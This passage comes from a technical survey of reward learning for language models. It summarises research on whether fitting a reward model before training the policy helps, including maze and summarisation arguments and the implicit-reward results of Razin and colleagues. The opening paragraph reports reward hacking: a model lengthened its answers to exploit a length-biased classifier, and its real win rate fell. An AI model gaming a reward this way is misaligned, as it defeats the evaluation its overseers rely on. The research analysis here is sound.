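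The reward was also easy to exploit. Expert answers in the examples tended to be longer, so the classifier gave longer answers higher scores. When the researchers kept the reward fixed during training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. The model's answers then nearly always scored higher than the expert's, yet the win rate fell to 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept the average near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table.

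The gains also varied between models. With a Gemma model, the inferred reward raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness equally raised it to 75.9%. With the model in the table, the equal weighting did worse than fine-tuning alone.

### Why a detour through a reward might help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone should learn a reward from examples instead of training the policy on them directly. The learned reward can't contain more information about the task than the examples do, and text that the model writes for practice adds none. They focus mainly on human preferences, where people say which of two answers is better, but argue that the same reasoning covers demonstrations.

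They first prove that fitting a reward first makes no difference in an idealised case. Any policy defines a reward for a whole text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the text's tokens. If the learner chooses from exactly these rewards, then fitting a reward to the preferences and finding the best policy for it, with the usual bonus for randomness, gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly.

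In practice, training a separate reward model helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts with and without one, using the same data, starting model and optimiser. With GPT-4o as judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 points higher with the reward model, whether they used all the data or only a fraction. The advantage also appeared when they replaced the judge with a calculation of how well each policy fitted the preferences while staying close to the original model. None of the other explanations they tested, such as the extra practice text, accounted for the whole gap.

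Their explanation is that a checker can be simpler than a policy. Checking a route through a maze requires knowing only where the walls and the exit are, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. A learner that fits a reward first tends to find a simple one, and then has to consider only policies that are best for simple rewards. The improvement comes from assuming that the true reward is simple, which narrows the search, not from new information. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the examples would then determine the policy everywhere.

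Swamy and colleagues supported this in three ways. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They then made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage of learning a reward model first shrank to about one point. Finally, they made judging harder by scoring summaries on how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written one. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Learning a reward model first gave no advantage in this test, which was the only one where they knew the true reward.

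Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models predicted people's preferences more accurately than rewards built from a policy's log-probabilities, even with the same data and starting model. They attribute this to the same cause, since a reward built from a policy has to contain all the information needed to choose actions.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge that part of the explanation. They prove that a policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to the original model's, can separate right answers from wrong ones even if the policy almost never produces a right answer. This measure depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and both can be tiny. If the chance of writing a correct proof rises from one in a billion to three in a billion while the chances of wrong proofs stay the same, the ratio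 distinguishes correct proofs from wrong ones, but the policy will still almost never write a correct one.

One experiment used the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Solutions are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. Rewards built from policies picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for separate reward models, but the policies themselves never produced a valid route.

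Razin and colleagues propose that rewards built from a policy depend too much on exact wording. Raising the reward for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In their experiments, these rewards did worse than rewards kept separate from the policy when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

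This offers another explanation for the finding that the detour helps, but doesn't refute it. It might also explain the results of two of Swamy and colleagues' tests. A two-word summary leaves little room for paraphrase, and when the score counts matching words, attention to exact wording helps. An experiment that varied the difficulty of checking but not how much the wording matters would help separate the two explanations.

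Learning a reward first can also produce a worse policy than training the policy directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) used another model's scores as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. Learning a reward first worked better when the reward model could represent the true reward but the policy was too limited to be optimal. It worked worse when the policy could be optimal but the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.
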